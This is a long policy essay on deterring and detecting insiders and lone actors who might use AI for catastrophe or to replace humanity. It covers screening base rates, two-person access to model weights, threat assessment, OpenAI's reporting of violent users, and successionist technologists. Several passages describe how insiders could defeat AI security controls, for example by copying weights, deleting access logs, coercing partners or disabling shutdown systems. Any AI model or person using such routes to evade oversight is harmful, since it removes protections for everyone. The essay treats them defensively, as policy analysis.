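Some insiders say openly what they believe. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, spent years defending suicide bombers to colleagues before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. His written evaluations were all positive. Bunn and Sagan write that nobody removed him because the procedure was slow, the army was short of psychiatrists, and he was about to move to another base, where others would be responsible for him. Some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory.

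Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants before Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaida. He had called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported him, although the rules required them to.

One study found that 97 per cent of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. But the study looked only at saboteurs, so it does not show how well worrying behaviour distinguishes them from other employees. Plenty of harmless employees also worry their colleagues, so a test that flagged them all would be useless.

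The same study found that 92 per cent of the cases followed a setback at work, such as a demotion or a dispute. Bunn and Sagan therefore recommend dealing with complaints properly and stopping managers from bullying their staff. An employer can do this without guessing which employees might become dangerous, but someone acting out of conviction may have no grievance to settle.

### Two people among ten thousand

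Suppose an AI company has 10,000 staff, and two of them would use its systems to cause a catastrophe if they could. A test catches 90 per cent of such people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. On average it will flag 1.8 of the two dangerous people and about 500 of the other 9,998, so only about one in 280 people flagged is dangerous. The test also has a 19 per cent chance of missing at least one of the two.

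No company could reasonably dismiss 500 people on those odds. A second, equally accurate test would cut the false alarms to about 25, but only if the two tests made their mistakes independently, and someone who can lie to one interviewer can probably lie to another.

Now suppose the company screens nobody but gives only 100 of its staff access to the model weights. If the two dangerous people are no more likely than anyone else to be in this group, there is about a 2 per cent chance that at least one of them is. If the company also requires two people to act together, both would have to be in the group, which has a chance of about 1 in 10,000.

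The real odds would be worse, because someone who wants access will apply for jobs that provide it and may also trick, recruit or threaten a partner. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10 per cent of the crimes involved several insiders working together. In 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland got around a bank's two-person rule by kidnapping the families of two managers, and stole £26 million.

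The company also has to count everyone who can get around its controls. Guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts in a database of guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. At an AI company, the equivalent of a guard might be an administrator who can grant himself access or delete the record of what he did.

Limiting access also makes screening more useful. Testing 100 people would produce about five false alarms, few enough to investigate carefully. Mistakes do less harm if the company temporarily moves people to other work instead of dismissing them. The Pentagon likewise does not treat removal from nuclear duties as a punishment, which makes it easier to remove thousands of people a year.

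Screening can find people who are drunk, in debt or openly threatening, but it will often miss someone who hides what he wants. Limits on access can stop him even if nobody suspects him.

### What AI companies disclose

AI companies have adopted some of these controls. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that access to its model weights required authorisation from two people, and that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The files are very large, so this limit gives the security team time to notice a theft. But that month Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that its new security standard had to withstand. Such insiders included employees who already had access to systems that process the weights.

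Anthropic's safety roadmap of February 2026 also set a goal of keeping central records of the company's most important development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) lists access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-risk programme.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) uses a scale of security levels devised by RAND. The third level is the lowest one meant to stop insiders, but the framework recommends only the second for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction.

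These documents describe controls but not how well they work. No AI company appears to publish an equivalent of the Pentagon's yearly removal figures, or the number of employees who can access its weights. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their monitoring secret, because an insider could use them to avoid detection. But publishing those two totals would help an insider little, and would let outsiders see whether access was shrinking.

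Employees can also reach more than model weights. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested*. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. Whatever the court decides, even a company that guards its weights well needs to consider who can enter the rooms where its leaders discuss them.

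### Should employers screen for beliefs?

Some AI researchers think machines should inherit the world, and few of them would sabotage anything. But it seems reckless not to ask anyone who could help kill everyone what they think about human extinction. The nuclear weapons programme already requires its personnel to have allegiance to the United States and a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". Aum had followers in the Tokyo police, so police forces also have reason to care about their officers' beliefs.

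*Preventing and countering insider threats and radicalism in an Indonesian research reactor* (Wisnubroto, Khairul and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme intended partly to detect radicalism. The programme assessed 20 people who worked directly in the reactor and judged all of them unlikely to be a threat. But nobody can tell whether the assessment would have caught an extremist, because the group was so small and included no known extremists.

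Screening for beliefs can easily become discrimination. In 1984, after Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused, asking how she could then claim to be secular. Two Sikh guards murdered her that October. Moving the guards might have saved her life, but it would have treated every loyal Sikh officer as a suspect because of his religion.

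American law forbids employers to discriminate based on religion, and California also forbids them to control their employees' political activities. It is unclear whether a court would treat a belief in machine successors as religious or political.

Concealment is a more practical problem. Suppose 200 of the company's 10,000 employees think AI should replace humanity, including the two dangerous ones. If everyone answered honestly when asked, the company could narrow its search to those 200. But the two who are planning something have the strongest reason to lie. If only they lied, the company would identify 198 harmless people and miss both dangerous ones.

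Like police infiltration, screening for beliefs can damage trust. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026), a proposal for biological research, warns that heavy surveillance may erode trust and discourage staff from reporting concerns. It recommends confidential reporting and safeguards against discriminatory profiling. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), from the US government's biosecurity advisers, says that overly burdensome checks could drive responsible scientists away from research on dangerous pathogens. Similar checks at an AI company might make it less safe if they drove away its most careful engineers.

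An employer can avoid some of these problems by questioning only people in the most sensitive posts, and only about the job. For example, it can ask an engineer who will control a model's shutdown switch whether he would use it if ordered to. Even if he believes that machines should inherit the world, he may answer yes and do the job well. If he answers no, the employer should give him other work at the same pay. Because he could lie, someone else should also be able to use the switch.

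## Lone actors who want people to die out

Someone who plots alone at home has no employer to move him to other work, as an AI company could do with an engineer it was worried about. He also has no accomplices who might inform on him and no group for an undercover officer to join. Because he wants people to die out, he has no popular support to lose, and the threat of prison won't deter him if he expects to die in the attack.

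People who attack alone usually say something beforehand. They complain to relatives, post on forums, write manifestos and sometimes confide in chatbots, so somebody may have a chance to stop them even when no threat would deter them.

### What lone attackers give away

Leakage occurs when a would-be attacker tells other people of an intention to do harm. In *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, Meloy and O'Toole (2011) count letters, blogs, videos and voicemails as well as conversation. A man who tells his brother that he is going to burn down a clinic has leaked. Saying only that nobody should have children is not leakage, because it expresses an opinion without an intention to do harm.

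*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 lone-actor terrorists. In 79 per cent of cases, other people knew about the person's extremist ideology. In 64 per cent, family or friends knew that he intended to take part in terrorism, and in 58 per cent, someone else knew details of his preparations. Many, but not all, of the 119 were socially isolated, and they fitted no single profile.

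In a 2019 FBI study of 52 lone attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015, other people knew about the attacker's preparations much less often, in only 25 per cent of cases, according to WaterISAC's summary for water companies, *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019). But 83 per cent of the attackers had earlier been hostile or aggressive, and 96 per cent had produced writings or videos for others to see.

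Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose their cases. Gill and colleagues included people whom the police caught while they were still planning, whereas the FBI studied attacks. A plot that a friend reports in time never becomes an attack, so a study of attacks will tend to miss plotters who told a friend. But the 96 per cent figure may exaggerate how much warning there was, because a manifesto that appears an hour before an attack gives hardly anyone time to act.

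People who notice something may also keep it to themselves, because they don't believe it or don't want to get someone they love arrested. Suppose five people each know something worrying, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. If the attacker has confided in only one person, the chance is 20 per cent.

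### How a threat assessment team works

Behavioral threat assessment means judging whether a person is moving towards violence, and managing the case. The judgment is based on the person's conduct, not on their opinions or whether they fit a profile. A team might consist of a police officer, a psychologist and somebody from the person's college or workplace. Borum (1999), written with colleagues from the US Secret Service's threat assessment centre, distinguishes making a threat from posing one. Many people who make threats never act on them, and some attackers never threaten anybody.

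A woman might call such a team because her brother, who has argued online for years that humanity should die out, told her last week that he was going to "do something about it".

At intake, whoever takes the call finds out whether anyone is in immediate danger. If the brother had just left home with a gun, the team would send the police straight away. Otherwise it opens a case and gathers facts from his family, his employer, his public posts and any criminal record. It also looks for innocent explanations, such as that he is writing a novel about the end of the world.

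The team then judges whether he is moving towards violence. It would worry more if he had chosen a target, tried to get a weapon or begun saying goodbye to people. It might arrange psychiatric treatment, help him keep his job, ask his family to lock up their guns or warn a possible target. If he has committed a crime, the police can arrest him. The team also sets a date to review the case, because even if he seems calm now, the risk could rise later, for example if he loses his flat.

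Profiling by belief would rank a philosophy student who argues every week that birth is a harm above a man who has never mentioned extinction but keeps photographing the back door of a clinic. The only characteristic shared by all the attackers in the FBI study was being male, which is too common to identify likely attackers. John Wyman, who headed the FBI unit behind the study, told UPI (2019) that there was "no checklist or scoresheet" for deciding whether someone is a threat.

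### Testing the TRAP-18

Checklists for assessing lone actors are meant to guide an expert's judgement, not replace it. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) describes one, the TRAP-18, which lists ten long-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance, and eight warning behaviours that tend to appear closer to an attack.

*The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a 2026 case study that the checklist's developer co-wrote, reports that four of these eight behaviours have distinguished attackers from other suspects in several studies. They are researching or preparing an attack, identifying with earlier attackers or with the role of a warrior, a burst of activity, and signs that the person thinks violence is his last resort. Leakage is not among the four, presumably because many people who talk about violence never commit it. It is therefore a good reason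 to open a case, but it doesn't reliably show whether the person will attack.

Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, pooled four studies of the TRAP-18 covering 238 people. The correlation between a person's total score and whether they had committed extremist violence was 0.62. The reviewers suspect that this figure is inflated, since the correlation for well-established tools that predict other kinds of crime is about 0.3 to 0.5.

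Researchers already knew the outcome when they scored each case, which may have led them to see more warning signs in the attackers. Results ranged from 0.21 to 0.82, and the highest came from a study with only two attackers among 44 people. All but one of the TRAP-18 studies relied on public information such as news reports, and one group of researchers found that such information left about half the checklist blank. The tool's lead developer co-wrote most of the studies and may earn royalties from it.

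The reviewers searched for research up to the end of 2021 and found no study that had scored people first and then followed them to see what they did. No one had measured how many harmless people the TRAP-18 would flag, either. As with the test for dangerous employees, real attackers are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms would flag far more harmless people than attackers.

Like the study of computer saboteurs, research on attackers alone can't show which signs distinguish them from other people. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of the public and found that no single factor predicted terrorism. The terrorists more often had contact with extremism and attitudes that supported crime or violence, but the public had experienced stressful situations more often. This may be partly because the public described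 their own lives, while researchers pieced together the terrorists' lives from published sources that could easily miss private troubles.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus, aged 25, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured others and destroyed the clinic's building.

Bartkus had set up a website with recordings in which he appeared to take responsibility for the bombing. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) quotes him calling himself "anti-life" and fertility treatment "the epitome of pro-life ideology". Prosecutors said he was motivated by the belief that people should not be born without their consent and that non-existence is best.

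Bombing one clinic could not have brought human extinction noticeably closer, so the attempt probably mattered more to Bartkus than its effect on the population.

The bomber attacked alone but allegedly had help. According to the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Daniel Park, 32, shared the bomber's views, sent him materials for explosives and stayed at his home for two weeks early in 2025. The two had met in anti-natalist forums, and a US attorney said that Park had tried to recruit others online (NBC Palm Springs' *New Details Emerge About Second Suspect in Palm Springs Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025)). Park flew to Europe four days after the bombing, but Poland detained him and sent him back. He died in custody before trial, weeks after prosecutors charged him (Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing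 suspect dies in federal custody*).

Park's flight suggests he feared prison, so the threat of prosecution might have influenced him, though it could not have influenced Bartkus, who meant to die. But helping a bomber was already a serious crime when Park allegedly sent the materials. Perhaps he didn't expect anyone to trace them to him.

Other people had partial information. Forum members could read the two men's opinions, which were legal. TheBlaze, a conservative news site, reported that relatives told investigators the pair had been "running experiments" in a garage. Records from an AI chat application showed that Bartkus had researched explosives three days before Park arrived.

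Each of these facts might have seemed harmless or ambiguous to the person who knew it. Together they would have justified a call to a threat assessment team, which could have asked what the experiments were for. But hindsight makes them look more ominous, and they don't show that anyone except Park knew Bartkus intended to attack. If nobody else did, Bartkus leaked very little about his intent, even though he revealed a great deal about himself.

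### Warning signs in conversations with AI

An attacker may tell a chatbot things that they do not tell their family. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it sent conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who could tell the police if they judged a threat to be imminent.

That June, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user for activity involving gun violence. Reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in and around the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge and then died by suicide. The law firm Edelson, which has campaigned over the case, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees had reviewed the activity and some had wanted to contact the police.

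OpenAI replied that it had seen no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had since loosened its criteria and would now report the same account. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. The ban therefore had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT or alerted anyone who could intervene. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

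OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published the same month, describes the newer procedure. Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and investigators assess the most serious cases with advice from mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a date. These steps resemble the first half of threat assessment, but a company that sees only conversations can't interview a user's relatives or check whether the user owns a gun.

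OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. The FBI passed his messages to the local sheriff, whose officers checked that she was safe and arrested him in May 2026. One officer thought the messages showed rehearsal and planning, not just venting (凤凰网 (2026), *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述"杀害前女友"计划，OpenAI报案了*). The man had also been harassing her directly, and she had kept screenshots. He had told ChatGPT he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none (박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). In August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

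In a less settled case, Brazilian police acting on a report from OpenAI arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Police in Florida also received only the user's side of the conversation. The missing replies might show that a user was writing fiction or that the chatbot had encouraged him.

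OpenAI made more than 200 such reports between July and September 2026, or at most about one per million of its hundreds of millions of users. That is still more than the 174 emergency requests and requests for users' content that governments sent the company in the first half of the year, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI says the reports are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo points out that the company has not said how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening (Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*).

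### Deciding whom to report

The Florida and Brazilian cases both involved named victims. Someone who wanted to cause an AI catastrophe would have no particular victim in mind and might be years from acting. OpenAI's newer criteria don't require a named target, but they still require the risk to be imminent, so a person who spends two years looking for a way to misuse a model may never meet them.

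Reporting everyone who tells a chatbot that humanity should die out would be far worse. Police would receive the names of philosophy students, novelists and depressed teenagers, nearly all of them harmless. OpenAI has said that referring too many users could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. Users who expected a police visit might also stop confiding in ChatGPT, which could not then direct them to a crisis line.

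Companies face legal risks whether or not they report users. Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge attack and victims' families have filed 37 lawsuits against OpenAI, and the government of British Columbia has filed another. The lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, notes that nobody has yet proved that a report would have prevented the attack. He adds that under Korean law a company risks a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy claim if it reports a user. A company that searches for dangerous conversations may also take on more responsibility than one that never looks.

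*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a Minnesota law journal, proposes a legal duty to report clear threats and an independent body of experts to decide difficult cases. The expert body would help most with people who hold extreme views and have begun to behave oddly. If it could pass cases to a threat assessment team instead of the police, companies could refer people earlier and do less harm to those they referred by mistake. The experts would need strict limits on what they could read and how long they could keep it.

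None of this would catch a careful plotter who ran an open-weight model on his own computer. The people companies notice will tend to be impulsive, unwell or undecided, and they may also be the easiest to talk out of an attack.

### Help and the fear of being caught

In the earlier model, a developer who planned to die, and so didn't fear prison, would make an attempt if he thought his chance of success was above 0.5 per cent. Suppose he thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of success if nobody reports him, but that there is a 60 per cent chance someone will report him in time. His overall chance is then 4 per cent, so he still goes ahead. The risk of being reported would deter him only if he thought it was above 95 per cent. If his estimate of 60 per cent is right, reports will still stop six in ten people like him, so reporting works on them almost entirely by prevention rather than deterrence.

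In the model, the lone actor has already made up his mind. But some researchers think that suicidal attackers reveal their plans partly because they want somebody to stop them. If so, a visit from a nurse or an old friend might achieve more than a warning about prison. Delay might also help with someone in a crisis, who may no longer want to hurt anyone a year later, though a patient plotter can use the extra year to find a better method.

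As with exit programmes, there is little good evidence that such help works. Treatment also has limits when someone's bleak view of life is a considered opinion rather than a symptom.

A threat assessment team would have needed only to persuade Bartkus not to bomb anyone, even if he still believed that birth is a harm. Other anti-natalists might have been the best people to try, since most of them reject violence and some already talked to him online. A forum moderator who knew of the team could also have called it if Bartkus began to talk about explosives as well as philosophy.

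## Technologists who want AI to succeed humanity

The best-known people who welcome a future run by machines have more to lose than a suicide bomber does. They have companies, shareholders and reputations, and most speak under their own names. Employers, investors and governments may therefore be able to restrain them, but first need to know what each person wants.

### Page, Musk and the boot loader

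In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans over machines. Musk retold the story in an interview released on 1 December 2026, which Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) translates into Chinese. By his account, he told Page at a birthday party in the Napa Valley that people must make sure humans, and not only machine consciousness, existed in the future. When Page called him a speciesist, Musk asked Page which team he was on. Musk says the argument led him to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

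Musk is a business rival of Page's, but the physicist Max Tegmark also heard them argue. Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page saw digital life as a desirable next step in cosmic evolution and expected a good outcome if people set digital minds free. A person who expects that has a reason to listen to evidence that the outcome would be bad.

Musk's position is harder to pin down. On 3 August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026) recalls. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. In October 2026 Musk wrote that it would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" if superintelligence reached other stars. The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo, in *Handing over humanity* (2026), thinks he has apparently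 made peace with humanity's replacement. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he recast his old warning but still had concerns about safety. The phrase fits either reading, because a boot loader hands over control but the computer keeps it and runs it at every start.

Musk's interviews since then suggest that he wants humans to remain. On 20 October he said that people could not expect to control machines far more intelligent than themselves, and that no individual could stop the race to build them, so he would rather take part than watch (Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026)). In the December interview he said humans should not step aside, because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is. He wants them to remain as a backstop, and his favourite future is one in which friendly AIs help people flourish. Earlier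 in the year, Zvi Mowshowitz had concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about human survival, provided the AIs were conscious and intelligent. The December remarks are evidence against that conclusion, though humans are needed as a backstop only until machines prove reliable.

### Sutton and the "Worthy Successor"

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on machines that learn by trial and error. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to augmented humans was inevitable. His argument has four steps:

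1. No government or organisation can impose a single plan on humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

If the argument is sound, succession will happen, but it doesn't follow that anyone should welcome it. Sutton encourages people to think of it positively, and he said in the same conversation that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". The first step of the argument also describes a situation that regulators hope to change. If governments agreed on limits and enforced them, Sutton would have reason to stop calling succession inevitable.

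He was blunter in a *Wall Street Journal* essay of October 2025, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". He may be willing to accept an outcome that he would never try to force on anybody.

In the same month as the Patel interview, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Sigal Samuel, who covered the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), saw staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Faggella told the audience that they could either tie their moral aspirations "eternally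 to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions".

Not everyone at the symposium was a successionist. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella called him brave for coming. But over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" no humans surviving, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

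The remark is chilling, but he may be easier to deter than it suggests. He said he could accept extinction, not that he wanted it. His V, the value he places on a catastrophe in the earlier model of the developer's decision, is therefore near zero, so even a small penalty should outweigh it. Telling him he might lose his job over the project could do a lot to deter him, even though telling him it might kill everyone would do little. Unfortunately, a bonus might also be enough to make him take the risk.

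### An argument about the label

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Émile Torres objects to the popular label "successionism", which Torres thinks hides how widespread one kind of pro-extinctionism is. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want posthumans to replace our biological species, perhaps soon. They hope to become these posthumans themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers.

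That complaint is fair to everyone who would not be uploaded. A biologist at the symposium told Vox that only a select group of people would make it through a merger with AI. But whether someone can be deterred depends partly on which future they want. Someone who hopes to upload their mind has to stay alive until uploading is possible, and would prefer to stay out of prison.

The label can also cover too many people. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism in 2022, wrote that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Vox describes several powerful technologists as supporters of the movement, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who listed its thinkers among his "patron saints" in a 2023 manifesto. But in the same manifesto Andreessen looks forward to a population of 50 billion people, which is hard to reconcile with wanting humans gone. Vox also cites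 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who told Verdon on X that "you cannot outaccelerate me", but that boast is about speed and doesn't show what Altman wants to happen to people.

Evidence of danger can change the minds of accelerationists who want humans to flourish. If it doesn't, fines and lost contracts can affect them as they would any other businesspeople.

### Handing over control

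In November 2026 much of the debate turned to a milder idea called handoverism. The essayist Scott Alexander had distinguished it from successionism a month earlier, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (2026). Successionists think AI should rule the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put those interests first, but think that giving control to AIs with the right values might serve them best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible, and says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

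Teslo's essay, published on 11 November, begins with a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her this was "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no alternative after superintelligence, and his greatest fear was that everyone would die. On 16 November, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley urged everyone thinking about AI to learn the word "handoverism".

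Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the view that AI should succeed humanity, as does a higher share of people in core jobs inside them. This is her impression after only three weeks of living in San Francisco, not a survey result. She asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

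A handoverist fears the same catastrophe as everyone else, so good evidence that an AI was unsafe ought to stop him. The man Teslo met is more like the developer who thinks someone will build the fatal system whatever he does. A credible agreement binding his rivals would probably influence him more than a threat would.

But after a completed handover, no human authority might be able to punish the people who had arranged it too soon. Any threatened punishment would therefore have to come before the handover, as it would for someone planning to kill everybody.

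### What they could lose

Most of these technologists depend on others who can withdraw their help. Anyone who provides that help can therefore put pressure on them, but the pressure should depend on what a person does rather than on an essay he has written.

| What he could lose | Who holds the lever | What should trigger it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| His post | His employer | Copying model weights or weakening a safeguard | The employer agrees with him, or he has already left |
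| Investment | Investors and directors | Hiding a danger or breaking an agreed safety limit | He is rich, or the investors want speed above all |
| Computing power | Cloud companies and chip sellers | Refusing to explain a large training run | His system needs few chips |
| Standing | Colleagues, conferences and customers | Calling for a takeover by force | He likes being an outcast |
| Legal permission | Regulators and courts | Breaking safety rules or obstructing inspectors | He works in secret or moves abroad |

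Some evidence suggests that these technologists care about their reputations. Vox could send Samuel to the symposium only if she agreed not to name anyone she quoted except the keynote speakers, because the guests knew that their view was taboo.

Investors may have some influence too. In July 2026 Sutton left another AI company to found Oak Lab, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. He then appeared on a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and mentioned that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing. One of them asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton said, and the host agreed. He may well have meant it, since machines could gain most of the power without making people irrelevant. Still, a founder who needs money has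 good reason to reassure investors. They could ask for more than reassurance, for example by making each stage of funding depend on an outside safety review.

Oak Lab's plans also show how restricting access to computing power could become less effective. The lab hopes to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning while it runs on 20 watts, less than many light bulbs use. Javed, Sutton's co-founder, says this is impossible with current technology but could happen in five to ten years. If he is right, people could run such a system on household electricity, and cloud companies could not stop them by refusing service.

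### Can institutions hold individuals back?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. It shows that a large company can hold back a product that has cost it a great deal of money. Any employee who wanted the model released, for whatever reason, had to accept the decision or break the rules.

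But OpenAI's leaders made that decision themselves, so it doesn't show that anyone could have forced them to make it, and nobody has suggested that a successionist was pressing for the release. The company released a later model in November. Shelving a release also leaves the model on the company's computers, where someone with access could still misuse it.

The law can put pressure on leaders who would rather not stop. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million and lose its European customers, but a new laboratory with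 no revenue could be fined at most €15 million and would have no customers to lose.

### Three hard cases

A leader who shares the view has no employer to restrain him, though in principle a board of directors can dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. The dispute wasn't about successionism, but it showed how weak a board's formal powers may be when the staff and investors prefer the leader. Some founders can't be outvoted. Page gave up running Google's parent company in 2019, but he and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, have kept enough special shares to outvote all the other shareholders.

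Staff who disagree with a leader can resign, but then they can no longer restrain the leader. Mowshowitz reports that the safety team at Musk's company xAI has left, and that Musk responded that safety was everyone's job there. The remaining restraints come from outside and can be strong, because a company with thousands of staff, huge data centres and government contracts is easy to find and has a lot to lose. Bar's observation that militant groups become easier to deter once they have territory and institutions probably applies to companies too.

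A founder with a private fortune doesn't need investors. A €15 million fine would cost someone with €10 billion only 0.15 per cent of his wealth. But he still needs chips, electricity and engineers, and much of his fortune is probably in shares that would fall if his project caused a disaster. A prison sentence would also take as many years from him as from a poorer person. Penalties that fall on him personally, such as prison or a ban on running an AI company, would therefore deter him much better than a fine on his laboratory.

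A researcher who leaves a company to publish its weights has put himself beyond his employer's reach, and nobody can take back what he publishes. Yet the law may deter him better than it deters an omnicidal developer. The earlier model punished the developer only if he failed, since success would leave nobody to arrest him. If the researcher succeeds, the police will still be there the next morning. Assuming that publication is sure to work, he goes ahead only if

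V > qL + K

Suppose publishing is worth 100 to him, his chance of being caught is 90 per cent and his other losses are 5. If prison is a loss of 50 to him, his total expected loss is 50, so he publishes. If it is a loss of 110, his total expected loss is 104, so he doesn't.

American federal law already allows up to ten years in prison for stealing trade secrets. That law does not apply to a researcher who trains a model at his own new laboratory and gives it away, because he owns the model. A rule against publishing dangerous models would have to cover their owners as well as thieves. Even then, someone who thought he was freeing a conscious being might steal a model and accept prison, and only his former employer's security could stop him.

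### Should it be a crime?

Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, has said that efforts to replace humanity with AI should be criminalised. One argument for this is that governments punish people who plan to kill one person, so it would be strange to let someone openly work towards the death of everyone. A criminal law would also give employees a clear reason to refuse such work, and it would threaten people with careers, who have the most to lose from a conviction.

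The main objection is that the law protects opinions. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American courts have protected even speech that advocates breaking the law, unless the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Faggella's talk did not come close to meeting that test. Few successionists call for violence, and some would be happy to wait centuries. A law broad enough to cover Sutton would punish him even though he says that change should be voluntary.

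If the law defined an effort to replace humanity by the developer's intent, prosecutors would have to prove that intent, and the developer could say he was building an office assistant. A ban on dangerous conduct, such as evading inspectors or disabling a shutdown system, would apply whatever he said. It would also cover a reckless developer who had never heard of successionism but whose system would be just as deadly. Courts could still impose a heavier sentence on a developer who intended to kill or forcibly displace people, as they do with other crimes. That would meet most of Bengio's concern without criminalizing essays that favor human replacement.

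On the public evidence, most of these technologists can be deterred like anyone else. Handoverists and accelerationists who want people to flourish fear a catastrophe themselves. Page, Sutton, Faggella and Musk have said very different things about humanity's future, but none of them is known to have called for killing anyone, and all have work or property that a court could threaten. The researcher on the balcony can probably be deterred too, as long as he cares more about his salary than about the cosmic level.

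The exception would be a developer so sure of his AI system that he would give up his career and freedom to release it. He might be senior and share every opinion voiced at the symposium, so his employer would be more likely to identify him by an attempt to copy the model's weights than by anything he said in conversation.
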